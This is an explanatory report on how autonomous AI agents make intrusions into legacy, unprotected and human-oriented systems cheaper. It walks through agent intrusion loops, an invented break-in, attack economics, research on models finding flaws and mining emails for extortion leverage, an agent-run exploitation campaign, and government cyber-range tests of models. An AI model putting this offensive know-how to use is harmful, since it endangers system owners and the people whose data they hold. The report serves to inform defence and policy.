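# Whether autonomous AI systems create cyber-security risks for systems not designed for them

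## Which systems were not designed for AI agents, and why are they still in use?

An AI agent is a language model that plans and uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search through documents. The same abilities make agents suited to breaking into computers, because an intrusion is also a long series of small technical steps, most of them dull. Security agencies and technology companies have warned that agents will make intrusions more common, especially in old and poorly protected systems. Much of the world's computing predates such agents, and its security implicitly relies on attackers being human. Whether the warnings hold up depends on both the agents and the systems they can reach, and those systems change slowly.

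### How an agent breaks in

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot act on another computer by itself. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to ordinary software that gives it a set of possible actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or reading a file. The model writes which action to take next, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. The model then checks whether the step worked and plans the next one in light of the goal. This loop can run for minutes or days without anyone watching it.

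An agentic offensive framework is software that directs one or more AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Developers usually write these frameworks for authorised security testing, in which the owner of a network pays someone to attack it and report its weaknesses. The framework gives a model things it lacks on its own, including a target, standard security tools, and a running record of findings to use later in the attack. It works the same way without the owner's consent, and attackers have widely used one open-source framework, ARTEX, since August 2026.

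In an invented example, an AI agent breaks into the network of a cheese wholesaler with forty employees. The agent first scans a range of internet addresses and collects the information each machine returns. One of the machines is the wholesaler's remote-access gateway, which staff use to log in from home. Its maker stopped issuing updates in 2021. The gateway has a well-known vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner has not permitted. An exploit, a working method of using the flaw, has been in circulation for years. The agent uses it to gain a foothold, the first access from which an intruder takes further steps.

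A foothold on the gateway is of little use at first because the gateway holds no customer records. The agent examines the machines that the gateway can reach, fails to get into two of them, and then finds an administrator's password in an old settings file. This password is a credential, a term that covers any password, key or token used to prove identity to a system. It also gives access to the order database and the cold store's controller. The intruder can now copy the customer list, lock up the orders and demand a ransom, or damage the cheese by warming the cold store.

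Automated attacks are much older than AI agents. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have spread across networks since the 1980s, and criminals have long scanned the internet for known flaws. But a worm follows the steps its author wrote down. It might well have got through the wholesaler's gateway and then stopped, because no author had foreseen that particular settings file. The middle of an intrusion has usually needed a person because every network is different. An agent can take over that part, which is where existing systems depend most on the intruder being human.

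### What existing systems take for granted

Few designers ever wrote these assumptions down, which is one reason they are hard to remove.

Access controls are mostly designed on the assumption that a person is behind each login. They check who may log in, then apply few further checks to what that user does. A clerk at an insurance company may have permission to open any customer's file, and the company accepts this because a clerk opens perhaps thirty a day. An agent with the clerk's credential could open all of them overnight, and each request would look legitimate. Scheduled programs have also had accounts for decades, but each does one predictable thing, so an administrator can write a rule for it.

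Owners also assume that attackers get tired and that their time costs money. Mediocre security is good enough if breaking it takes a skilled person a week and what it protects is worth a few hundred pounds. Much small-business security depends on a calculation like this, though usually nobody has made it. The calculation fails if AI agents can do that week's work for much less money.

Some systems depend on attackers not noticing them, such as a forgotten test server or a factory controller that uses a protocol few outsiders know. Internet-wide scanning had already made this less reliable before AI agents arrived, but a human intruder who found an unfamiliar machine still had to look for the manual to learn what to do with it. A language model may have had the manual in its training data.

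Finally, defenders expect to have days to install a fix after the maker publishes it. A careful owner tests the fix first, then waits for a quiet evening to install it. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority, expects AI tools to strain this routine by exposing long-hidden flaws in quick succession. He told organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. In October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites, and governments and companies hurried to update, as Burrows (2026) reports in *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Edinburgh City Council took its whole website offline, according to O'Sullivan (2026) in *National Cyber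 Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*.

The phrase "not designed for them" therefore covers three different groups of systems, and arguments about AI and security often shift between them.

A legacy system is hardware or software that is still in use even though its maker no longer supports it or its owner can no longer easily update it. The wholesaler's gateway is one, and no fix will be released for new flaws found in it.

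An unprotected system is a system of any age that lacks basic controls, such as a login requirement, a changed default password or current updates. A security camera installed this morning with its factory password is unprotected. fromIT's *AI attack tools are finding forgotten systems in minutes*, which comes from a security firm, lists old websites, default passwords and open logins as the typical cases. The two groups only partly overlap. A very old system can have good controls, and a fully supported web server becomes unprotected if its owner ignores an update like the one for PHP.

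The remaining systems are well kept, with current software and sensible passwords, but their permissions and limits were designed for human users, as at the insurance company. Some are very new. The NCSC has argued that the use of AI inside critical infrastructure has enlarged the attack surface there, meaning all the points at which an outsider can try to get in (Woollacott, 2026, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*).

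An owner's options depend on which kind of system it is. An owner can change a default password in a minute at no cost, but may have to replace a legacy system. The insurance company has no update to install and would have to rethink how much any one account may do in a night. Official figures cover almost entirely legacy systems, so estimates for the other two groups are closer to guesswork.

### How many legacy systems there are

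British officials class a system as legacy if it relies on an end-of-life product, is no longer supported by its supplier, is impossible to update, is no longer cost-effective, or otherwise carries an unacceptable level of risk. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that about 28% of central government systems met this definition in 2024. Reported figures ranged from 10% to 60% among central government bodies, from about 10% to 70% among police forces, and from about 10% to 50% among National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts. These figures come from a survey rather than inventories, and around 15% of respondents could not give an estimate. According to the department, most private companies use a broader definition, which would raise the government's share.

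Counts of individual systems are more reliable but cover less. According to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, 63 of them rated red, meaning that operational and security risks had both a high likelihood and a high impact. Re:State, a Westminster think tank, reported that 319 systems were under assessment by January 2025, nearly a quarter of them red. A data centre company supported its report. The 319 were assessed under a risk framework for legacy systems, so presumably all of them were outdated and nearly a quarter fell into the worst class. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* and TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology* seem to misreport this as one in four government computer systems running on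 outdated technology. The rise from 228 to 319 does not necessarily mean that the stock grew by 40% in a year, because departments may have become better at reporting legacy systems.

Less is known about how exposed these systems are than about how many there are. The British government checks the security of its critical systems through a scheme called GovAssure. In the scheme's first year, 35 departments assessed 72 systems and found serious gaps. Officials left out legacy systems because many of the controls on the checklist could not apply to them. The National Audit Office found that, as a result, nobody at the centre of government had detailed information on the risk from legacy technology, or on whether departments had taken steps such as isolating it from the rest of their networks. A new method of collecting the data was due in autumn 2026, according to the UK government's *Understanding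 our digital systems*.

The United States has no total of any kind. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, calls the extent of federal legacy technology unknown in GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). Agencies do not even share a definition. The Department of Defense, for instance, calls a system legacy when it is due to retire within three years, which would leave out an old system that nobody plans to retire. GAO therefore took another route. It asked 24 agencies to name the three legacy systems they most needed to modernise, scored the resulting 69 on 16 attributes such as age, vendor support and security risk, and picked out the 11 with the worst scores. Those 11 are between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Six of them, with ages and dates as the agencies gave them in 2025, show the range:

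| What the system supports | Agency | Age in years | Age of oldest hardware in years | Makers' support | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax processing | Treasury | 59 | 1 | In place | No complete schedule |
| Clinical and patient administration | Health and Human Services | 55 | 1 | In place | End of fiscal year 2035 |
| Radiation monitoring | Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | 16 | Wholly lapsed | December 2028 |
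| Aeronautical information | Transportation | 31 | 16 | Partly lapsed | 2030 |
| Biometric information | Homeland Security | 30 | 13 | Partly lapsed | September 2026 |
| Certain dams and power plants | Interior | 23 | 23 | Wholly lapsed | August 2027 |

A system's age is a poor guide to its risk. The Treasury's tax system dates from the 1960s but runs on nearly new hardware with support in place. The system behind the dams and power plants is the youngest of the 11, yet its makers no longer support any part of it. Two other findings are more relevant to AI agents. Seven of the 11 systems have known vulnerabilities that only modernisation can remove, and eight cannot adopt "zero trust", in which a network checks each request instead of trusting whoever is already inside. One agency reported that its system could not support multi-factor authentication, the now standard requirement for a second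 proof of identity besides the password. Trusting whoever is already inside looks like the most dangerous of these older practices when the intruder is an agent that can probe every part of a network without tiring.

These audits mostly concern large systems deep inside an organisation. An intruder first meets the edge devices, which are the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways on the boundary of a network, where anyone on the internet can reach them. A device reaches end of support when its manufacturer stops looking for defects in it and issuing fixes. In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the NCSC jointly warned that state-backed hackers were using unsupported edge devices to get into modern, fully supported networks. The warning, CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices*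 (2026), does not estimate how many of these devices there are. CISA also ordered federal civilian agencies to list theirs within three months and to replace those already past their support date within a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. The need for a list suggests that many agencies did not know how many they had. The order does not bind hospitals, councils or private companies, which were only encouraged to do the same.

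One unsupported device at the edge of an otherwise well-maintained network can expose the whole network, so the share of organisations at risk may be much larger than the share of systems that are legacy.

Good counts are harder to find for industrial control equipment and hospital devices. Industrial controllers open valves, switch current and run refrigeration. Many were built when only people in the same building could send them commands, and they do not check who sent a command. Burrows reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, has listed electricity switching, sluice gates, dams, manufacturing lines and refrigeration among the processes that now depend on such technology, and has cited recent attacks on refrigeration in French supermarkets as a sign of how easy a target it is. The Interior Department's system is the one clear example of such equipment among GAO's 11. For hospitals,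 the British range of 10% to 50% covers all the technology in NHS trusts. It does not count scanners and infusion pumps separately or show how many of them an intruder could reach.

### Why owners keep them

Replacing a working system costs money now to prevent a loss that may never come. In a survey of British public bodies by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, half of respondents said that budgets for dealing with legacy systems frequently went to something else. For example, the agency that licenses drivers and vehicles put off modernisation and used the funds to cope with a change in electric vehicle policy. The National Audit Office counted 228 legacy systems, and in March 2024 departments had no fully funded plan for 120 of them. Managers have little reason to object when money is diverted, because they are not rewarded for preventing outages or break-ins. The department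 names this lack of reward as a root cause.

Delaying replacement makes it harder to afford, because old systems cost more to run each year and use up money that could have replaced them. The department estimates that maintaining a legacy system often costs three to four times as much as maintaining a modern one. Bodies such as NHS England spend 70% to 85% of their technology budgets on upkeep. Similarly, in the United States, GAO found that operations and maintenance took 79% of planned federal technology spending for 2025, although it could not tell how much of this went on legacy systems.

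Part of the extra cost comes from lost knowledge. Eight of GAO's 11 systems use outdated programming languages, including COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and assembly language, whose instructions are written for one type of processor. Fewer people can work in these languages every year, so programmers who know them can charge more. Where the supplier has also gone out of business or dropped the product, the owner may have nobody to ask how the system works or how to move its contents elsewhere.

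Organisations keep old systems partly because they lack money and staff, but also because replacing them is dangerous. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has been trying to modernise its health records since 2001 and has abandoned three attempts. The fourth began in 2017 and reached five medical centres before the department paused it in 2023, after veterans and clinicians complained that the new system did not meet expectations. A hospital manager who knows this history could reasonably decide to keep the old system. Air traffic managers face the same choice with less room for error. In 2024 GAO reported that 105 of 138 American air traffic systems were rated unsustainable or potentially unsustainable, and that replacement projects could take more than 12 years on average once planned.

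Even a small change can be hard to make on a system that must not stop. CISA's order on edge devices requires agencies to install available updates immediately, but only if doing so will not break an essential function. A hospital scanner or a chemical plant's safety controller may also be approved in only one configuration, so installing a new operating system can mean retesting the whole machine. The maker has little incentive to pay for that on a model it no longer sells.

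"For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," NCSC chief Horne said in a November 2026 speech launching the agency's annual report, as quoted by O'Sullivan. The NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, includes the same phrase and calls for urgent investment. Horne warned that leaders who fail to invest or to replace outdated technology will have to explain themselves when there is no food on the shelves, the lights are off and businesses have failed. Horne expects a possibly unprecedented rise in the number of incidents within months. By this account, AI lets attackers find and use, at a much larger scale, weaknesses that organisations have put up with for years, rather than giving them new ways to attack.

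The warning is more about AI in general than about agents. In the same set of documents, the NCSC expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up familiar techniques rather than to hand entire attacks over to autonomous systems. Horne has good evidence for the narrower point about neglect. Ransomware crippled Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council of Scotland's Western Isles, in November 2023, and public auditors later found that many of the weaknesses involved had been identified in 2021–22 but not fixed.

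"On the cheap" is still only half right as an explanation. It fits the western isles council and a public sector that spends around 30% less on technology than comparable organisations. It fits the veterans' health records much less well, because the trouble there was four large projects rather than a shortage of them, and it does not explain the insurance company whose clerks can open every file. It also does not suit systems that cost several times as much to maintain as their replacements would. The harder problem seems to be getting anyone to take responsibility for the change. In June 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) described outdated and insecure systems as common across the public sector. The government accepted in October that the work needed stronger coordination. According to the UK Parliament's *Government unable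 to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), it promised to produce an action plan for setting up a taskforce by the end of the year.

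## Why would agents endanger weaknesses that have lasted for years?

An owner whose system has had the same flaw for ten years without trouble may reasonably conclude that the flaw is harmless. The argument that AI agents change this is mostly about money. It has four premises:

1. An attacker who wants money attacks a system when the expected gain is greater than the cost of trying.
2. Many weak systems have escaped because attacking them cost too much, not because they were secure.
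3. Agents make attempts much cheaper without making them much less likely to succeed.
4. Many owners will not remove the weaknesses before attackers get to them.

If all four are true, many systems will come under attack for the first time even though nothing about them has changed.

An attack is worth making when p × V > C, where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker gains from a success, and C is the cost of trying, which the attacker pays whether or not the attempt works. Costs that arise only after a success, such as the cost of laundering a ransom, are subtracted from V, not added to C.

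This rule describes criminals better than governments. A state that wants to be able to cut off another country's electricity is not seeking profit. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Horne, the NCSC's chief, has traced three-quarters of a year's attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure to hostile states. But even a state has a limited number of skilled hackers, and if each attack takes less of their time, they can also attack lower-priority targets.

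### An invented example

Suppose a lettings agency with eight employees set up a tenant web portal in 2014 and moved to a new one in 2019. Nobody switched off the old portal, which still holds tenants' bank details. The figures in both tables below are invented.

A human attacker would need about 24 hours of work, valued at £50 an hour, and would have a 10% chance of getting in. The stolen data would bring in £4,000. An agent would cost £40 to run but would be less capable, with a 5% chance of getting in.

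| | Human attacker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt (C) | £1,200 | £40 |
| Chance of success (p) | 10% | 5% |
| Gain from a success (V) | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Expected gain (p × V) | £400 | £200 |
| Average result of an attempt | £800 loss | £160 profit |
| Chance of success needed to break even | 30% | 1% |

The human attacker leaves the portal alone. The agent succeeds half as often as the human would but still makes a profit, and it would do so even if it failed at 98 out of 100 such portals. The unreliability of language models therefore matters less here than in most of their uses.

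An example with 61,100 exposed systems of differing value can show how the number of targets changes when the cost of an attempt falls tenfold and the chance of success stays at 10%.

| Gain from a success | Number of systems | Expected gain | Worth attacking at £1,200? | Worth attacking at £120? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 100 | £10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| £20,000 | 1,000 | £2,000 | Yes | Yes |
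| £4,000 | 10,000 | £400 | No | Yes |
| £500 | 50,000 | £50 | No | No |

The number of worthwhile targets rises from 1,100 to 11,100. This roughly tenfold increase depends on how many small targets there are for each large one. If the number of systems worth at least V is proportional to 1/Vᵃ, a tenfold fall in C multiplies the worthwhile targets by 10ᵃ, which is about 3 when a is 0.5, 10 when a is 1, and 32 when a is 1.5. The value of a for forgotten systems is unknown, but it is probably not close to zero, because small firms vastly outnumber large ones.

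The calculation also keeps V fixed, which overstates the attacker's likely gains. Bank details lose value as more go on sale, and an eight-person agency may be unable to pay a ransom. Attackers would also have to negotiate with thousands more victims, unless agents did that too.

### Rare software and small victims

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) put this argument in academic form in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. An attacker pays that cost once per program, however many people use it. Software with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than software with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have concentrated on popular products. Honest researchers have done the same, because finding flaws in obscure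 programs earns them little money or recognition. This has left a "long tail" of rarely used software that almost nobody has examined.

The researchers tested this on 200 Chrome extensions, small browser add-ons with fewer than 1,000 users each. They gave the code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, and asked it to report any vulnerabilities. It flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, including three of high severity. One extension relied on a web address whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could have bought it and attacked the extension's users. When the researchers wrote to the developers, one replied and fixed the problem.

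The model cost $270 to run, or $90 for each severe flaw, not counting time spent checking. Carlini and colleagues judged this too expensive for a criminal. Companies with millions of users pay an average reward of only $501 for a comparable flaw, and a flaw in a program with a few hundred users is presumably worth far less. They expected the calculation to change as models became cheaper. A small model from 2024 was already over 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was at launch, and better at finding passwords in emails.

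They also expected language models to raise V. Ransomware attackers make the same demand of every victim because tailoring it would take a person's time. A model can read a victim's files and work out what that victim would pay most to keep private. Language models found about twice as many passwords as a conventional search tool in half a million emails from Enron, the collapsed American energy company, though they cost roughly $60 to $100 to run instead of $1.50. Another model, asked only to describe the people each employee was writing to, correctly identified a man having an affair with a colleague.

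Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not build and try out exploits itself in the extension test, but agents have since gained that ability. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by a venture capital firm, reports that on 31 August 2026 one person directed a few hundred agents at a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents, which ran on a cheap model that anybody can download, wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days and broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools.

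Schools are the kind of victim the argument predicts, with little money and often weak security. But the software was popular, so the campaign is better evidence about small victims than about rare programs, which may still cost too much to attack. Hughes (2026), in *Cybersecurity’s Economics Are Broken. Automation Alone Won’t Fix It*, estimates that a working exploit takes roughly $2,000 and a few hours to produce. Hughes runs cybersecurity services at IBM, which benefits from concern about attacks, but this figure is not especially worrying for rare programs. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who spent even $1,000 up front would need several thousand potential victims to expect any profit. At $2,000, most of the extensions they considered would still be safe unless tailored extortion made each victim worth much more.

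### Whether cost was the protection

Nobody can observe why an attack did not happen, so the evidence that the cost of attacking weak systems protected them is indirect. The extensions fit the idea well, since a cheap search turned up serious flaws in programs that few people had any reason to attack. It also fits that attackers ignore most published flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which uses data from the tracking company VulnCheck, reports that 1.4 flaws were newly known to be exploited for every 100 newly published in the first half of 2026, down from 2.7 in late 2023. Some of the ignored flaws are useless in practice, but many are probably just not worth the effort.

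Finding more flaws would probably not be enough to make agents dangerous, because attackers already ignore most published flaws. Garrity traced 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with the help of AI and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. To increase the danger, agents would have to reduce the work needed to use a flaw, which means writing the exploit, finding the systems that have the flaw, and working through each network after gaining a foothold.

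Some weak systems were already being attacked before criminals had agentic frameworks. Ransomware crippled the Western Isles council in 2023, for example. Where thousands of organisations run the same flawed product, ordinary scripts have long let criminals attack each one with little effort. Agents should make the largest difference to systems that need individual attention from an intruder, such as a portal that one firm commissioned for itself or a network with an unusual layout, because these are the systems that the effort of an attack has mainly protected.

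### Search, repetition and learning

According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC says agentic frameworks have four advantages over human attackers who lack them: they work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. Some of these advantages change C in the inequality and others change p.

Exhaustive search mostly raises p. A person who breaks into a network of 400 machines might examine the 20 that look most promising, but forgotten passwords tend to be on the other 380. An agent can examine all 400, so its chance of success depends on whether it recognises the password when it reads it. The NCSC says that a key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

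The drawback for an attacker of examining 400 machines instead of 20 is that it produces far more suspicious traffic. The NCSC finds current frameworks easy to detect, although it warns that future ones may be quieter. But detection depends on somebody watching, and nobody is watching the lettings agency's old portal. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that routers and remote-access gateways typically cannot run the usual monitoring software, and that intruders who hid on such devices with one piece of malware stayed for nearly 400 days.

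Running many attempts in parallel helps an attacker less than it may seem to. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But 100 attempts on one well-kept system are not independent, because they will all fail if the system has no usable flaw. Spread over 100 different systems, they produce two successes on average, and each attempt costs the same as it would if run alone. Running them in parallel does, however, leave less time to warn others. The print-management campaign compromised 11 organisations within 26 seconds of its launch, so none of them could have learned from the first.

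Learning from failure also raises p. A conventional scanner that gets an error message records it and moves on, while an agent can try something else. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, a model operating Facebook through a script used its early errors to correct itself and finished the task. This learning usually lasts only as long as the framework's record of it, since the underlying model does not change. That may be long enough for one campaign, because a lesson from the first school can help with the next 300.

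### How quickly a fix becomes an exploit

Publishing a software fix also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one and see what changed. This comparison used to take a specialist days or weeks. In November 2026, Google reported finding an AI framework designed to analyse security fixes and generate exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*).

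Attackers may sometimes not need the fix to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose own agents, given only a rough idea of what a flaw concerned, found it before the public fix came out. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret among a few people until the fix is ready, which becomes hard if a rumour is enough for an agent to find it.

Security companies' figures for "time to exploit" seem to be falling sharply, but the companies measure different things. In the table below, Google's figures come from Kutscher and from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. VulnCheck's come from Garrity, Flashpoint's from its own *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, and Rapid7's from Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within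 a week of disclosure*.

| Company | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including its subsidiary Mandiant | Mean time from the release of a fix to exploitation, negative if exploitation came first | 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2021–22, 5 in 2023, −1 in 2024, an estimated −7 in 2025 |
| Flashpoint | Mean time from disclosure of a flaw to first observed exploitation | 745 days in 2020 |
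| VulnCheck | Median time from publication of a flaw to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Share of exploitation that starts within a week of disclosure | 71% in the third quarter of 2026 |

The time attackers need is two years, nearly three months or less than zero, depending on the row. VulnCheck counts every flaw that attackers began exploiting during the period, including flaws published years earlier, which lengthens its median. Google's average can go below zero because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before the maker knows of them and can issue a fix. Of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant analysed for 2023, 97 were zero-days. A larger share of zero-days lowers the average even if attackers get no faster at turning fixes into exploits.

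Google's series shows the sharpest fall of the four but provides the least evidence about agents. Nearly all of the fall came before 2025, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

More recent figures conflict. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. But Garrity found that attackers targeted about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI has been "real but modest" and that the warnings go further than the evidence supports. This is the best evidence against those warnings, but the data end in June 2026, before attackers started using ARTEX. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery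 and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

Owners are often slow to install fixes. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a report by the credit-rating company Moody's, which found that organisations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. If most attacks begin within a week of disclosure, as Rapid7's figure suggests, a typical owner is exposed for more than two months. Most of that exposure existed before agents. Cutting the attacker's preparation from five days to four hours adds little to the exposure of an owner who takes 87 days, but it can expose an owner who installs fixes within three days and would previously have finished before the attack was ready.

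Owners of legacy systems can't take part in this race because they have no fix to install, but it can still harm their systems. A new version of a product often shares code with the old one, so a fix for the new version can reveal a flaw in the old version that the maker will never repair. As AI helps makers fix more flaws in current products, attackers will have more of these hints.

### Old attacks at a larger scale

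The main objection is that agents add no new kind of attack. Describing recent incidents, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that attackers could already get everything the agents' tools gave them. Kutscher attributes the great majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and organisational failures. On this view, an owner who ignored the danger in 2023 has no new reason to worry.

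In the November speech, Horne accepted that these flaws have been tolerated for years but disagreed that this makes them safe, because attackers can now exploit them "at a scale that was once unimaginable" (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026).

Horne's argument is stronger, because an attack can satisfy p × V > C without a new technique. Advance-fee fraud was carried out by post long before email, but it became a widespread nuisance once messages cost almost nothing to send. A method from 2014 would be enough to break into the lettings agency's portal. The objection does count against the claim that agents make existing defences useless, but the NCSC does not claim this.

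Horne's evidence is weaker than the logic. He pointed to the number of flaws that makers are now fixing, including more than a thousand in a single month in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. This shows that AI finds flaws quickly, but it does not show whether criminals use them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials conceded at the time that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, however, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

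The NCSC's formal forecasts have reached similar conclusions since May 2025, when it published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. In these assessments, terms such as "likely" and "almost certainly" refer to set ranges of probability. The NCSC judged that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without current updates. It also expected a divide between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not, because it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by then.

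The NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved throughout. That judgement now looks too cautious. A person was still in charge of the print-management campaign, and it was perhaps not "advanced" in the agency's sense, but agents did the research, wrote the exploits and carried out the break-ins.

In June 2026, the NCSC judged that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The Straits Times reports a stronger NCSC judgement from November, that a ransomware attack that uses AI-powered malware against Britain's critical infrastructure is highly likely by 2028. The agency draws on classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot check how it reached either judgement.

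### Obscurity and industrial equipment

Many engineers have taken comfort from the fact that industrial equipment is hard for outsiders to understand. A water company may have wired and labelled its controllers in a way that only its own staff understand. An intruder who reaches one still has to learn which of its 300 outputs opens the sluice gate.

Obscurity is part of C in the inequality, and agents lower C by doing some of the learning themselves. Carlini and colleagues make this point about internet-connected devices such as cameras. Criminals who control thousands of different devices have mostly used them only to flood websites with traffic, because an internet connection is all the devices have in common. An agent could explore each device and find out what else it can do.

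The researchers tested something similar on web servers, though not on devices. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of five applications written in four programming languages and told it to change each one so that it would leak users' passwords. The same instructions worked on all five at the first attempt, although the model failed to restart one of them. The differences between the applications did not protect them. But all five are well-known products with public documentation, whereas a controller from 1998 may have only a paper manual.

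Rare equipment is also hard to practise on. The agents in the print-management campaign built a test laboratory before they attacked anyone, because they could get the software. They could not have obtained a dam to test in the same way. An agent that learns by trial and error on a working plant is likely to trigger alarms or an automatic shutdown, which the plant's operators will notice.

Attackers who want to extort money only need to stop the plant from working, and they can often do that by locking the ordinary office computers that staff use to run it. The attacks on French supermarkets' refrigeration are evidence that attackers can reach such equipment, but not that agents understand it, since nothing in Burrows's account suggests that AI was involved.

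Obscurity was never much of an obstacle to states, which can hire engineers and wait. Burrows also reports that Britain and EU countries blame Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people in winter if it had succeeded. Obscurity has instead kept away criminals, who could not justify the cost of a specialist. It probably still gives some protection against criminals causing precise physical damage, but much less against them shutting systems down and demanding a ransom.

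## What can agents do to realistic networks in tests?

An agent's low price matters little if it usually fails partway through a break-in. Researchers cannot test this by attacking other people's networks, so much of the evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to test how far an attacker can get. The most informative ranges belong to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models before and after their release. AISI's results have changed so fast that figures from early 2026 are already a poor guide to what current agents can do.

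### A company network in 32 steps

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company. An agent starts on a machine with standard security-testing tools and has to complete 32 steps, from mapping the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No defenders try to stop the agent, according to LLM Pentest Papers, a site that summarises such research. Each run has a fixed budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

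*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With 100 million tokens, which cost about £65 a run, Opus 4.6 averaged 15.6 steps, nearly half the steps in the range.

Each tenfold increase in tokens added a similar number of steps, about six for Opus 4.6, and AISI found no budget at which extra tokens stopped helping. An attacker can therefore make up for a weaker model by spending more, but if the trend continued, the next six steps would raise the price of a run to about £650.

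Half a break-in may be useless to a criminal, but a modest gain in reliability can turn an agent that almost never finishes into one that usually does. If an agent had the same chance q of completing each step and could not retry, its chance of completing all 32 steps would be q³², which is 3% when q is 90%, 19% when q is 95% and 72% when q is 99%. Real agents can retry, and real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are not a forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

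AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models of February 2026 completed fewer than 1.5 steps on average. Mythos Preview also failed in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the control equipment. A newer version of the model finished the range in three of ten attempts in May. A seven-step simulation is limited evidence of how agents would perform against a water company whose wiring only its own staff understand, but the May result makes it less likely that industrial equipment is beyond their abilities.

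### Zero Energy

Agents could get through The Last Ones partly because AISI had deliberately included a route through it. Real companies don't deliberately do this, so AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network has no intentionally planted route, and its design went through a security review by the NCSC and threat modelling, in which experts list the ways somebody might attack.

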